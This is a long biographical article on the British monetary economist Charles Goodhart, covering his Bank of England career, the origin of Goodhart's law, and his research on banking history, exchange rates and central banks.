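# Charles Goodhart: career and ideas of a British monetary economist

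## Career in outline, education and early research, 1936–1968

Charles Goodhart (born 23 October 1936) is a British economist who works on money, banking and central banks. He spent seventeen years as an adviser at the Bank of England, then seventeen in a chair at the London School of Economics (LSE). Outside his field, people know him mostly for Goodhart's law, the claim that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. In *Whither Now?*, a memoir for the *BNL Quarterly Review*, Goodhart (1997) doubted that he ranked as an eminent economist, writing that he had become a leading figure in a few areas but had "added nothing to the body of accepted theory". Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank, rated him much higher, calling him the éminence grise behind both the theory and the practice of monetary policy in *Lifetime achievement*, a profile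 that the trade journal Central Banking published with its award.

His main posts and honours:

- 1962–65: Prize Fellow of Trinity College, Cambridge, and assistant lecturer in economics
- 1965–66: economist at the Department of Economic Affairs, a government ministry
- 1966–68: lecturer at LSE
- 1968–85: monetary adviser at the Bank of England, with the rank of Chief Adviser from 1980
- 1985–2002: Norman Sosnow Professor of Banking and Finance at LSE, and from 1987 deputy director of its Financial Markets Group (FMG)
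- 1990: Fellow of the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences
- 1997: CBE (Commander of the Order of the British Empire), for services to monetary economics
- 1997–2000: member of the Bank's first Monetary Policy Committee
- 2002–04: adviser to the Bank's governor on financial stability
- 2009–16: economic consultant to the investment bank Morgan Stanley
- 2021: Central Banking's lifetime achievement award

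Most of the later dates come from LSE (2024) and the British Academy's *Professor Charles Goodhart FBA*. The early dates are less certain. According to Central Banking, he was at the ministry until 1967, but Goodhart dates his move to LSE to 1966.

The Bank and the FMG planned a one-day conference in London on 1 October 2026 for Goodhart's 90th birthday. The Bank of England's programme, *The Future of Money* (2026), listed Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, for the opening remarks and the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier for the keynote. Several papers concerned stablecoins, privately issued digital tokens with a value tied to an ordinary currency. Goodhart was to introduce and then join a panel on past debates in monetary economics.

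### Central banks and the money supply

A central bank issues a country's money, sets its short-term interest rate and lends to banks in a crisis. Notes and coins make up only a small part of what people spend. The rest is bank deposits, which a commercial bank creates whenever it makes a loan by crediting the borrower's account. The money supply is the total of cash and bank deposits. M1 is a narrow measure of it, and £M3 is a broad one that adds interest-bearing sterling deposits.

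Goodhart wrote in 1970 that the assets people accept in payment had changed in the past and could change again. The Bank of England quoted this in its call for papers for the 2026 conference, with digital money in mind.

A central bank influences the total amount of money mostly indirectly. When it raises its interest rate, borrowing costs more, banks tend to lend less, and deposits tend to grow more slowly. It acts more directly in a crisis. A bank keeps only a fraction of its deposits in cash and lends out the rest, so even a sound bank can run out if enough depositors want their money on the same day. A central bank issues cash, so it can supply what the bank lacks. The United States had no central bank before 1914, and Goodhart's first research was about how its banks managed without one.

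### Eton, Cambridge and the problem of expectations

The Reserve Bank of India's biography of Goodhart gives his birthplace as London, while others give Oxford. His father, the legal scholar Arthur Lehman Goodhart, moved the family from Cambridge to Oxford in 1936, the year Charles was born, so Oxford is plausible but not certain.

At Eton, Goodhart concentrated on history and languages from the age of 16 and gave up mathematics before starting calculus. He tried to teach himself calculus on the boat to America in 1960, and tried again in a class at Harvard, largely without success. In 1997 he wrote that he had always needed more mathematics to become "a really good, rounded economist". But he also thought that mathematics without a knowledge of institutions and history led to empty formalism, and that historical knowledge without theory was wordy, vague and often wrong.

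He entered Trinity College in October 1957, after two years of compulsory military service, and studied economics because his father intended him to have a career in finance, probably in New York. That plan changed after he unexpectedly got a first in his first-year exams. Economics appealed to him because it seemed so unsettled. At school he had been taught that there was one correct date and one proper proof, but his university teachers admitted that a question might have several possible answers and that all of the existing ones might be wrong.

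Nicholas Kaldor, Richard Kahn and Joan Robinson, all followers of Keynes, dominated the Cambridge faculty. By Goodhart's account, the faculty taught economic history very well and statistics at an elementary level, but offered nothing he would later recognise as econometrics, the statistical estimation and testing of economic relationships. He also recalled that it had no one very good in monetary economics after Dennis Robertson retired. In his final year he shared tutorials with James Mirrlees, a future Nobel laureate who had just switched from pure mathematics. Their tutor plainly preferred Mirrlees, which somewhat annoyed Goodhart.

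The undergraduate work Goodhart remembered best was a paper for the Marshall Society, the Cambridge economics society, on G. L. S. Shackle's theory of how people decide when they cannot know the future. Shackle thought people weigh a single possible gain against a single possible loss, which is simpler than the usual approach of listing the possible outcomes, attaching a probability to each and comparing averages. In his theory, each outcome has a degree of potential surprise (how astonished you would be if it happened) and an intensity of anticipation (how strongly the thought of it grips you). Attention settles on the good outcome for which the two together have the most force, the "focus gain", and on the equivalent bad outcome, the "focus loss". Goodhart illustrated this with a three-dimensional graph in multi-coloured plasticine.

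He still thought in 1997 that the theory made sense for either/or risks. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, airports emptied more than any calculation of the odds would have justified. When people feared that beef might give them the human form of mad cow disease, consumption fell as sharply in Germany, which by his account had no cases in its cattle, as in Britain. The theory fits less well where an outcome can take any value along a scale, as prices and quantities can. Even there, Shackle argued that building up a full set of probabilities takes more time than it is worth, and that people would then have to ask how far to trust those probabilities, how far to trust that judgement, and so on endlessly.

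This contributed to Goodhart's lasting disagreement with rational expectations, the hypothesis that people use the information available to them to forecast the economy without systematic error. He accepted the weakest version, that people will not go on making the same mistake forever. He rejected the version in which everyone knows the true model of the economy, since "no one knows the 'true' model". A modelling convention between these two versions is to assume that the people inside a model expect whatever that model predicts. A decent argument for this convention is that once expectations can differ from the model's predictions, the modeller has to choose the errors, and with enough freedom can get almost any result.

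Goodhart granted that the convention was logically more seductive than the claim about the true model, but he thought it was false and led economists to underestimate herding and sudden swings in markets. Gathering information takes time and money, so it is rational to stop before collecting all of it, and people can save most by copying others who may know more. A model in which everybody already holds the correct expectation leaves out this copying. For the same reason he saw no use for models with a single "representative agent" wherever expectations mattered. He wanted economists to study limited rationality and learning instead, though he sketched that programme in only a few lines of the memoir. He expressed these views at sixty, after a career in policy. Rational expectations became a leading idea in macroeconomics only in the 1970s, so he can hardly have been arguing against it as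 a student in 1960.

### The Harvard thesis and two banking histories

Britain offered no graduate training in economics in 1960, so Goodhart went to Harvard, where he hoped to work with James Duesenberry on business cycles. Slumps were usually much shorter than booms, but the models of the time predicted long slumps, while surplus capital slowly wore out, and short booms that ended when the economy reached capacity. He finished the two-year master's course in one year, because most of it repeated what he had learned at Cambridge, and began research in the autumn of 1961.

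He wanted to know why the American economy had rebounded so sharply after the collapse of 1907 but not after 1929. To answer this, he needed quarterly or monthly national income figures, because annual totals blur the timing of a fall and a recovery. No such figures existed for 1906–09, so he changed his question to suit the data that did exist. Frequent data on money and banking were plentiful, and included the "call reports", the balance sheets that banks had to file when the authorities called for them.

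The new one concerned the demand for cash, which in a farming country rises and falls with the seasons. As historians usually tell it, banks in the American interior drew on their balances in New York each autumn to pay for moving the harvest, which left the New York banks short of reserves. There was no central bank to issue extra currency for a few weeks, so a shock in autumn could do far more damage than the same shock in spring, and the panic of 1907 broke in October. Goodhart tried to work out how this seasonal strain interacted with the business cycle and with sudden shocks. He thought earlier studies had got much of this wrong and that he had put it right, though he claims to have done so only "to my own satisfaction".

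He completed the thesis, *National Banking System Reactions to Seasonal Variations, 1900–1913*, by June 1962. The Reserve Bank of India dates the doctorate to 1963, which may be the year of the formal award, though the sources do not explain the difference. Some biographies instead give the thesis the title of the book that grew out of it, *The New York Money Market and the Finance of Trade, 1900–1913*, which appeared in 1969.

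He had come to monetary economics through history, and in 1962 he knew little of the efforts by Milton Friedman and colleagues at Chicago to revive the theory that money drives the economy. He came across their work when Duesenberry, who knew he was an expert on the period it covered, showed him a manuscript chapter of Friedman and Anna Schwartz's *A Monetary History of the United States*. Friedman and Schwartz thanked him in the preface for his help, and in 1964 he wrote one of the first British reviews of the book.

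He returned to Cambridge in 1962 with a fellowship at Trinity and tried the same method on Britain. After the near-failure of Barings bank in 1890, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, George Goschen, had required the London joint-stock banks to publish monthly reports. Nobody had systematically collected and checked these, even though the banks dressed up their balance sheets for publication. Goodhart spent most of 1963 and 1964 turning them, and whatever other monthly economic data he could find, into usable series, a job he called a tedious chore. The result, *The Business of Banking, 1891–1914*, came out in 1972, with the data printed so that "nobody should ever need to repeat that exercise".

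The two books cover nearly the same years, one in the United States, which then had no central bank, and the other in Britain, which had the Bank of England. Writing them also got Goodhart used to working from the monthly figures of actual banks, which few monetary theorists did.

### The National Plan, LSE and a popularity equation

Cambridge economists spent much of the early 1960s arguing with their American counterparts about how to measure capital and explain growth. Goodhart recalled Joan Robinson and the visiting Robert Solow of MIT arguing "hammer and tongs". He found the debate intriguing at first and then sterile, and said he had distrusted growth theory ever since. He also had a more practical reason to leave Cambridge. The chairman of the faculty had led him to believe that his chances of tenure depended on serving two years as its secretary. He agreed, realised how much his research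 would suffer, and took the first good job he could find elsewhere.

Goodhart worked at the Department of Economic Affairs, which the Labour government had set up after its election in 1964 to raise Britain's growth rate by planning on the French model. The National Plan aimed at growth of 4% a year. Each major industry had its own forecasts, and Goodhart checked that those for energy and for housing and construction were consistent with the other industries' forecasts and with the 4% target. The plan did not adequately provide for the balance of payments. Faster growth would draw in more imports, but the government would neither ration imports nor devalue the pound, as nearly all its senior economic advisers privately urged it to do. It devalued in 1967, by which time Goodhart had returned to monetary economics.

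LSE specialised in the subject. Richard Sayers led the historical and institutional side, and Harry Johnson, who held a joint chair with Chicago, ran the theorists' weekly seminar. Goodhart joined as a lecturer in 1966. He continued his work on British banking history and in 1967 finished a survey of current UK monetary policy for an international comparison. The editor did not publish it until 1973, by which time it needed a postscript.

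The other new project had little to do with banks. With R. J. Bhansali he took the Gallup polls on how the public rated the government and asked how far the state of the economy could account for the ups and downs. The technique was regression, which finds the weights that make a set of explanatory figures fit the past as closely as possible. In outline:

popularity = constant + *a* × unemployment + *b* × inflation + effects of the political cycle + unexplained remainder

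If voters blame the government for a bad economy, *a* and *b* should be negative. The political-cycle terms allow for changes in support at different stages between elections. "Political Economy" appeared in *Political Studies* in 1970, and Goodhart believed it was the first serious empirical article in its field, which is nearly right. In *The Relationship Between Government Popularity and Approval for the Government's Record*, Hudson (1985) traced the research to Goodhart and Bhansali and two Americans, John Mueller and Gerald Kramer. Mueller's first paper also dates from 1970.

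Other researchers took up the idea, but the equation has held up less well. By the mid-1980s nearly every study had found a significant link between popularity and the economy for some period, but the link tended to fail when researchers extended the period or used it to forecast. In *The Economic Determinants of U.S. Presidential Approval*, Berlemann and Enkelmann (2012) collected 87 estimates for American presidents. Of the 73 that included unemployment, only 37 found a clear effect in the expected direction. The results for inflation were slightly better. Both effects were robust in very long data series but inconsistent in shorter ones. Voters may have changed what they hold a president responsible for, or the relationship may not be linear. The American figures cannot show whether Goodhart and Bhansali were right about Britain in the 1960s, but they are a reason not to treat the weights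 estimated for any one period as permanent.

In 1968 the student revolt reached LSE, and Goodhart found the atmosphere there impossible for academic work. For some years the Bank of England had been borrowing young monetary economists from the universities, one at a time, for two years each. When the Bank phoned him, he was glad to go, and he left a study of the gold standard unfinished.

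## Monetary control at the Bank of England and the origin of Goodhart's law, 1968–1985

### Radcliffe, the IMF and the monetarists

When Goodhart arrived at the Bank in 1968, he was effectively the only person there who knew the latest monetary theory well. Most of the Bank's economists followed the 1959 Radcliffe Report, the product of an official inquiry in which Richard Sayers of LSE had been a key figure. The Radcliffe committee thought that a modern financial system offered so many close substitutes for money that controlling the quantity of money would achieve little. If people had less money, they would use other liquid assets instead, and velocity (the ratio of national income to the money supply) would rise to compensate. On this view, the government managed the economy mainly through the budget, with limits on pay and prices in a crisis, and the Bank raised interest rates mostly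 to defend the pound.

Britain needed support from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 1968 because the 1967 devaluation did not seem to be improving the trade balance. The IMF's economists put part of the blame on lax monetary policy. As Goodhart describes their method, they first agreed forecasts of output, prices and trade with the borrowing country. From these they worked out how much money people would want to hold, subtracted the money they expected to come in from abroad, and set the rest as a ceiling on "domestic credit expansion". The country had to stay under the ceiling to receive the next part of its loan. The method worked only if the demand for money was predictable, which the Radcliffe committee had denied.

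Goodhart's first task was to explain the new ceiling inside and outside the Bank, while maintaining some pretence that the British had devised it themselves. This grew into a permanent job explaining the Bank and the monetarists, the followers of Milton Friedman, to each other. His colleagues came to see him as almost the resident monetarist, but the monetarists he met at conferences in Konstanz considered him an "unreconstructed Keynesian".

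### "The importance of money"

A simple version of the demand-for-money function is:

log(M/P) = a + b log Y − c(r − d)

Here M is the quantity of money, P the price level and Y real income. The symbol r is the market interest rate on other assets, and d is the rate that banks pay on deposits, so r − d is the interest people give up by holding money. The constant c measures how strongly they respond to that gap.

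Much of the argument between the two camps was about the size of c. Suppose the Bank sells government bonds, which takes money out of circulation. If c is large, a small rise in interest rates will make people content to hold less money, and their spending will hardly change. If c is close to zero, higher rates will not have this effect, and people will cut their spending until the money they have is enough. Radcliffe's followers expected the first result and strict monetarists the second.

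The Bank asked Goodhart to find out which was right for Britain. *The importance of money* (Goodhart and Crockett, 1970) used quarterly figures from 1955 to 1969 for three measures of money and two interest rates: a three-month rate on loans to local authorities and the yield on Consols, government bonds with no fixed repayment date. Its first equations related money to income and interest rates in the same quarter. They fitted closely but made little sense, since in four of the six, people seemed to hold more money when interest rates rose. Money and income had both grown throughout the period, and two series that share a trend will fit each other well even if neither affects the other.

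They then assumed that people close only part of the gap between the money they have and the money they want in any one quarter. With this change, all six interest-rate effects had the expected sign. The long-run elasticities were:

| Measure of money | Local authority rate | Consols yield |
|---|---|---|
| M1: cash and current accounts at the London clearing banks | −1.05 | −0.80 |
| M2: cash and all deposits at those banks | −0.09 | −0.35 |
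| M3: cash and UK residents' deposits at all UK banks | −0.21 | −0.51 |

An elasticity of −1 means that if the interest rate rises by a tenth, for example from 4% to 4.4%, people will eventually want to hold a tenth less money, which in 1970 meant about £1,500 million less.

These results, together with a survey of mostly American studies, led Goodhart and Crockett to reject both extremes. People did respond to interest rates, but not nearly enough to make monetary policy useless. The demand for money was more predictable than the Radcliffe committee would have imagined, though "probably not predictable enough to be used as an instrument of short-term policy". When they used changes from quarter to quarter instead of levels, the equations explained at most 22% of the variation. The M3 estimates were especially weak. They covered only 26 quarters, starting in 1963, and income had no statistically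 significant effect in either M3 equation in the table.

They were also cautious about cause and effect. Money tended to move before income, with the correlation peaking at two or three months and again at four or five quarters. But this timing did not prove that money caused the changes in income, just as visiting a travel agent before going abroad does not cause the trip. The Bank tended to buy government bonds when their prices fell, so higher spending could itself increase the money supply.

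For the same reason, they did not expect the old relationships to survive a change of policy. If the authorities altered the "rules of the game", the "old-established regularities might cease to apply". An appendix makes the same point about the demand for money, whose past behaviour might be a poor guide if the authorities began trying hard to control the money supply. This is very close to Goodhart's law, which was formulated five years later.

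### How the relationship broke down

The authorities had limited lending by the main banks more or less continuously since 1939. John Fforde, the Bank's director for home finance, thought that the limits made banking less efficient and that borrowers increasingly found ways round them. Goodhart's estimates gave the Bank another argument for ending the limits. If the demand for money was stable and fell when interest rates rose, the Bank could control the money supply through interest rates alone. Treasury officials worried about a credit explosion but relented after long discussions, and in 1971 the Bank announced the change in a paper, *Competition and Credit Control*.

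The banks now competed hard for deposits by offering rates close to those in the money markets, notably on certificates of deposit, which the holder can sell before they fall due. In the formula above, d began to rise along with r.

As an invented example, suppose c is 0.02 per percentage point. If r rises from 5% to 10% and d stays at 0, the gap widens by five points, and the amount of money people want to hold falls by about 10% (0.02 × 5 = 0.10). If d instead rises from 3% to 8% along with r, the gap stays at two points and the amount does not fall. Someone who had estimated c correctly but left out d would still expect a 10% fall.

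Competition brought deposit rates so close to lending rates that some favoured borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it. This "round-tripping" increased both loans and deposits without anyone spending more.

£M3 grew much faster in 1972–73 than incomes and interest rates could explain, even though interest rates had reached 13% by the autumn of 1973. M1 stayed predictable and grew more slowly as interest rates rose. This fits Goodhart's explanation, because current accounts paid no interest, so competition for deposits did not raise the interest rate on M1. Goodhart was on leave for much of 1972–73, writing his textbook *Money, Information and Uncertainty*.

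The Bank's own follow-up gave him some support. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche (1974) found that adding the interest rate on certificates of deposit to the equation helped explain total and company holdings of M3 since 1971. He also gave reasons why 1972 and 1973 might be an unreliable guide to the future. Hacche had only a few quarters to work with, and finding a variable that explains a surge after it has happened is easier than predicting one.

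Monetarists had a simpler explanation, which was that policy had been too loose. In their view, the demand for money need not have changed. Banks created more money than people wanted to hold, people spent the excess, and prices rose. The timing fits, since £M3 surged and then slowed before inflation did the same. Goodhart agreed that policy had been "far too weak" in hindsight and that the housing and property boom had got out of hand. Economists still disagreed about how much of the new money people had been happy to hold. The behaviour of M1 and Hacche's result suggest that people wanted to hold much of it, but the later inflation suggests that they did not want all of it, though the oil shock of 1973–74 also pushed up prices. Nearly all British monetarists became more convinced that broad money was the measure to watch.

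### The 1975 footnote

In 1975 the Reserve Bank of Australia invited Goodhart to a conference in Sydney, along with the American economists James Tobin and Richard Cooper. He had noticed that demand-for-money functions had gone wrong in most developed countries in 1972–74, and that the worst failure was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen to rely on. He turned this into a joke in a footnote to his paper on British monetary management.

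He has since quoted the joke in two forms. The usual one, in his short account of the phrase, *Goodhart's law* (2018), is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". In his memoir it became "whenever a government seeks to rely on a previously observed statistical regularity for control ...". He cites the same 1984 collection of his papers for both. The first is probably the original text, and it is more careful because it includes the words "tend to".

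Goodhart called the law a throwaway line based on "some limited empirical observation". According to an interviewer quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he later said he was better known for it than for "maybe hundreds of more serious academic articles". But he did come to use it seriously, and in Goodhart (2006) he asked whether it could help explain the euro area's inflation record.

Economists often compare Goodhart's law with the Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas published in 1976. Lucas argued that people adapt their decisions to the policy they face, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. He offered a theory of behaviour and suggested a remedy, which was to model the decisions that produce the statistics. For £M3 this would mean modelling how banks set their deposit rates. A function that includes r − d may then still hold after a change that invalidates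 one with r alone. Goodhart's footnote offered no theory or remedy. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the Lucas critique but is a little more general, because it also covers officials who want to be seen to meet the target they have set. They may change their own behaviour, or ignore banks' manipulation of the figures.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that the law concerns real regularities, not chance correlations, and that these regularities depend heavily on the institutions of the time.

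The best-known version of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities. McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following Keith Hoskin, who had written about the law and accountability a year earlier. Strathern was concerned with whether a figure still measures what it should. If teachers teach to the test, for example, exam marks become a worse measure of what students know. Goodhart's footnote was about the relationship between two figures. Round-tripping aside, £M3 could have counted deposits accurately in 1973 and still have lost its old connection with incomes.

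The £M3 episode illustrates the 1970 warning about changing the rules of the game better than it supports Goodhart's law. Britain had no published monetary target in 1972–73, and nobody was holding £M3 to a fixed figure. The banks changed their behaviour because the Bank had removed the lending limits.

The pattern across countries is stronger evidence, but it has another possible explanation. According to Goodhart, each country tended to choose the measure with the most stable record. Some of that stability was probably luck, so the chosen measure would tend to become less stable afterwards even if nobody changed their behaviour. This explanation applies less to Britain, where the Bank preferred £M3 largely because it could trace changes in £M3 back to lending.

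### The corset and monetary base control

Towards the end of 1973 the prime minister, Edward Heath, wanted slower money growth without higher interest rates, which would have raised firms' costs while he was telling them to hold down prices. That left only direct controls. Fforde asked Goodhart to set out the options, and both preferred a limit on the growth of interest-bearing deposits. A bank could not refuse money paid into a current account, but it could discourage other deposits by paying less interest on them, so the limit pushed deposit rates back down. It also looked different enough from the old lending limits that the Bank would not obviously be returning to them. Another colleague, Gilbert Wood, named the scheme the "corset".

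At first it worked well, and £M3 growth slowed rapidly. When the authorities brought it back during the sterling crisis of 1976, the banks were better prepared. In the "bill leak", a company borrowed by selling a short-term bill, guaranteed by its bank, to an investor who might otherwise have made a deposit. The company had its loan and the investor had something almost as good as a deposit, but neither appeared in £M3. This fits the law, including Strathern's version, much better than the events of 1972–73 do, because the authorities' pressure on £M3 made it a worse measure of how much credit the economy was receiving.

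The 1976 crisis also led the government to publish monetary targets. Goodhart saw the benefit of a published figure as a guide, but after 1973 he would not support a rigid rule. Christopher Dow, the Bank's chief economist, was more sceptical. The governor, Gordon Richardson, set out the Bank's position in a 1978 lecture, *Reflections on the conduct of monetary policy*. The lecture went through many drafts, partly to reconcile Dow's and Goodhart's views.

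In 1979 Goodhart, Michael Foot and Tony Hotson published a paper on monetary base control in the Bank's *Quarterly Bulletin*. Under this system the central bank fixes the total of cash and bank reserves, known as the monetary base, and lets the market set interest rates. Banks need reserves to back their deposits, so limiting reserves should limit the money supply. Goodhart believed this was unworkable with British banks, and he wanted to publish the case against it before it could look like opposition to a new Conservative government. The main practical difficulty is that when customers draw on their overdrafts, a bank needs more reserves the same day and cannot call in other loans in time. The central bank must then either supply the reserves, and so give up control of the base, or let overnight interest rates jump.

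Brian Griffiths and Gordon Pepper, who advised Margaret Thatcher, strongly favoured base control. Its supporters can reply that banks would hold more spare reserves once they could no longer count on the central bank to supply them, so their existing habits are a poor guide to how the system would work. This is a good reply, and its reasoning is much the same as that of Goodhart's law. Britain never tested this argument. The subject was too arcane to interest Thatcher as much as monetary targets did, and the arrangements the Bank published in August 1981 left its basic methods unchanged.

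### The Thatcher government's £M3 target

The Conservatives won the 1979 election, reaffirmed a target for £M3 and in 1980 made it the centrepiece of their medium-term financial strategy. They also gave up incomes policy and the use of the budget to fine-tune demand. Congdon wrote in *Some aspects of the transmission mechanism* that the government seemed to have adopted the monetary theory of inflation and national income. The Bank, and Goodhart in particular, warned ministers that the link between £M3 and incomes was too unreliable given how heavily they were relying on it. Ministers wanted the policy to look firm and published the targets without caveats.

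In October 1979 the government abolished exchange controls. Banks could then avoid the corset by doing business abroad, so the authorities removed it in the summer of 1980. Goodhart and his colleagues expected business to return to the banks' books and forecast that £M3 would rise by a little over 2% in the month, but it rose by nearly 5%. Goodhart, writing seventeen years later, dated the rise to June 1980 and said the figures arrived in late July, but the rise may have happened in July.

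Most of the senior people involved were on holiday. Thatcher was in Switzerland and discussed the figures with monetarists there before the Bank had a proper chance to explain them. By Goodhart's account, she came home unsure whether the Bank's officials were "fools or knaves". She regularly criticised them for the growth of money, but the tone changed whenever they pointed out that slowing it would require still higher interest rates.

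£M3 kept growing fast, and for several years the Bank anxiously expected the extra money to feed into spending, but it never did. Inflation fell at almost exactly the rate the government had wanted, which Goodhart put down to high interest rates, a strong pound and a tougher line with the unions. The long rise in the velocity of £M3 ended in 1979. Thatcher's adviser Alan Walters encouraged the economist Jürg Niehans to study the question. In 1981 Niehans concluded that narrow money was the better guide and that policy had been, if anything, too tight, and the Bank broadly agreed.

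This was a serious setback for the view that fast growth in £M3 reliably leads to inflation. It is less clear whether the target itself broke the relationship, because the removal of exchange controls and the corset changed banking at the same time. The government retreated to several targets at once, and after 1983 the new chancellor, Nigel Lawson, looked to the exchange rate as an alternative. Goodhart liked to quote a governor of the Bank of Canada on the general experience: "We did not leave the monetary aggregates; they left us." He has credited the remark to two different governors, Gerald Bouey and John Crow.

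### Leaving the Bank

Goodhart became a Chief Adviser in 1980 and soon afterwards moved into the home finance division, alongside the officials who ran the Bank's operations in the money and bond markets. Those officials had not welcomed economists when he first joined, but by the 1980s many of the young economists who had started in his section had gone on to work in the markets. He had turned down such a move once or twice, although he understood that he would need the experience to reach one of the very top jobs.

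The only promotion Goodhart could realistically hope for was Dow's post as executive director for economics. When Dow retired in 1984, the new governor, Robin Leigh-Pemberton, gave it to John Flemming, who was younger than Goodhart and a close friend of his. Goodhart found out almost by accident, when he heard those who had won promotion discussing what would happen next. A couple of weeks later he had a brief, formal word with the governor, and nobody else spoke to him about his future. Apart from interludes such as a mission to Hong Kong in 1983, he had done much the same job for sixteen years, and he was thirteen years from retirement. He could see himself becoming "both bitter and stale", and in 1985 he left for a chair at LSE.

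## The LSE chair and research on markets, banks and crises

### A named chair and a new research centre

By 1985 academic economics had become much more mathematical, and Goodhart thought his technical skills, "weak at best", had deteriorated further at the Bank. According to his memoir, some of his future colleagues at LSE doubted that he still counted as a professional academic economist. Even if he did, they worried that he would take one of the few chairs that could go to someone younger and more proficient.

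Eric Sosnow escaped from Poland before the Second World War, became a financial journalist in London and later built up a firm that financed trade with the Eastern bloc. He wanted to endow a chair in banking and finance in honour of his son Norman, who had died in an air crash. The appointments board, which included people from outside the universities, considered Goodhart's background suitable.

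Academic research had changed while he was away. In 1968 economists thought it slightly disreputable to involve PhD students in their own research, but by 1985 this was normal. Research now needed teams, and LSE had no money to pay for them. Its main economics research centre did not cover money or finance. Mervyn King, then an LSE professor, had the idea of filling the gap with a Financial Markets Group (FMG), funded by City firms. The FMG would do basic research that might help the City in the longer run, but not direct consultancy.

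The FMG's first donors were Citibank, County NatWest, Investors in Industry (3i), Salomon Brothers and Nomura. David Walker, the first chairman, and the Bank of England helped raise the money. The FMG opened with a party on 14 January 1987. Goodhart remembered being joint director with King, though some biographies call him the deputy. He regarded the FMG as King's creation. When King left for the Bank in 1991, David Webb took over and moved the work somewhat towards finance. From 1993 a public funding body, the Economic and Social Research Council, largely matched the private money.

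By July 1997 the FMG had published 268 discussion papers, which were mainly theoretical and statistical, and 97 special papers, which were mainly about institutions and policy. Goodhart wrote or co-wrote 32 of the special papers, about a third, but only 18 of the discussion papers, 15 of them with other people. His colleagues had been partly right about his skills. In his research on currencies, he relied on a succession of PhD students for their time and the latest statistical techniques, while he supplied the data and the ideas.

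### What moves exchange rates

In standard efficient-market theory, prices already reflect all public information, so they should move only when something unexpected happens. Goodhart had watched the foreign exchange market for years at the Bank, and it did not seem to work like this. When he asked the Bank's dealers why a currency had suddenly risen, they usually told him, "More buyers than sellers!" News appeared to explain only a small part of the movement in exchange rates, with a few exceptions such as the American money supply announcements of 1980–82.

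One possible answer was private information, such as a bank's knowledge of its own customers' orders. But most economists believed that even central banks traded too little to move the major exchange rates for long. If so, it was hard to see how an ordinary customer's order could move them. Goodhart made this puzzle the subject of his inaugural lecture in 1987, "The foreign exchange market: a random walk with a dragging anchor".

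News arrives all day, so separating the effect of one item from the next requires data at intervals of an hour or less. Official statistics are the easiest news to study because everyone knows when they are due and agencies collect forecasts beforehand, so the surprise can be measured as the published figure minus the forecast. Goodhart began with hourly exchange rates and moved on to rates for every minute. He then persuaded Reuters to let him record its screens continuously from 9 April to 3 July 1989, including banks' exchange rate quotes and the news headlines.

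He and his co-authors found that:

- exchange rates absorbed scheduled economic news within about five minutes
- the extra volatility after an announcement died away in about twenty minutes
- unscheduled news took significantly longer to absorb
- over periods of less than five minutes, a rise in the quoted rate tended to be followed by a fall, and a fall by a rise

Markets respond quickly to scheduled news, which supports the standard theory, but they also move a lot when there is no news, which is hard to reconcile with the theory.

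The reversals are harder to interpret because the Reuters screens showed indicative quotes, in which a bank advertised roughly where it would trade without committing itself to that price. The screen displayed the latest quote, even if another bank was offering a better one. If one bank's quotes were always slightly higher than another's and the two took turns updating the screen, the quoted rate would go up and down even when the market had not changed. The gap between buying and selling prices was also a matter of convention, and dealers could be too busy to update their quotes when the market was most volatile. There was no record of actual trades.

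Reuters had better data from its electronic broking system, where banks entered firm offers for stated amounts and other banks could accept them on screen. It was reluctant to release these data because of confidentiality, but it had videotaped the system for seven hours on 16 June 1993 as publicity and gave Goodhart the tapes. He, Takatoshi Ito and Richard Payne used them to write a series of papers. The tapes were a much better record of trading, but they covered less than one working day and only a fraction of the market.

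Goodhart's main claim, that public news cannot explain most short-term currency movements, has held up well. The main weakness of the work is that it used data on quotes but not trades, so it could not show what does explain them. Economists who later obtained longer records of trading, notably Martin Evans and Richard Lyons, found that the balance between buying and selling orders accounted for much of the daily movement in the dollar–mark rate, as the dealers had joked.

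### Why money exists

Goodhart's textbook *Money, Information and Uncertainty* came out in 1975, with a second edition in 1989. Some biographies date the first edition to 1973, perhaps because he was writing it around then.

Its title summarises its explanation of why people use money. If everyone knew the future and knew whom to trust, a shopper could pay with a promise, and the shopkeeper could pass that promise on to a supplier. In practice, a seller cannot easily find out whether a stranger will pay. Money lets them trade anyway, because the seller only has to trust the money.

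The convenience of private traders explains why some kind of money is useful, but not why it is nearly always a government's currency. Goodhart later took this objection seriously, arguing in a 1998 article on two concepts of money that the state's power, including its power to demand taxes in its own currency, explained the history of money better than traders' convenience did.

### Why banks might need a central bank

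The cost of information is also central to Goodhart's theory of banking. In *Why Do Banks Need a Central Bank?* (1987), Goodhart asked what makes banks more fragile than other financial firms. The usual answer was that they run the payments system. James Tobin and others therefore wanted banks to hold only safe assets against the deposits people use for payments. Goodhart thought this would remove most of the profit along with the risk, so the business would move to firms outside the rule, much as he had seen happen with the corset.

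He also argued that payments were not the real source of the problem, because a mutual fund could provide them too. Suppose savers put £100 into a fund and £100 into a bank, and the assets of each fall to £90. Every £1 unit in the fund is now worth 90p, so nobody gains by leaving first. The bank, however, still owes its depositors £100. Those who withdraw the first £90 get all their money back and the rest get nothing, so every depositor has a reason to run.

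Banks promise a fixed value because depositors who cannot judge what a bank's loans are worth prefer a fixed claim. A loan to a small firm, for example, has no market price, and the bank knows much more about it than its depositors do. Goodhart concluded that banks would need a central bank's support even if they stopped handling payments and took only fixed-term deposits, which would make a run slower but not impossible.

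Lawrence White, an economist sympathetic to free banking, had replied in advance that people value the certainty of a deposit and might not want to make payments from a balance that changes every day. The run on American money market funds in September 2008 supports both of them. Investors had liked these funds partly because they promised a constant price of $1 a share, but that promise also gave investors a reason to withdraw before others did.

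### *The Evolution of Central Banks*

Goodhart's historical research had already led him towards this subject. *Charles Goodhart's Contributions to the History of Monetary Institutions* (Bordo and Schwartz, 2002) summarises how his work on the United States contradicted the usual story that banks in the interior drained New York of funds each autumn. When he counted all the ways of moving money, he found that these banks were sending it to New York, where interest rates rose as the city paid for the crops and there was no central bank to relieve the strain.

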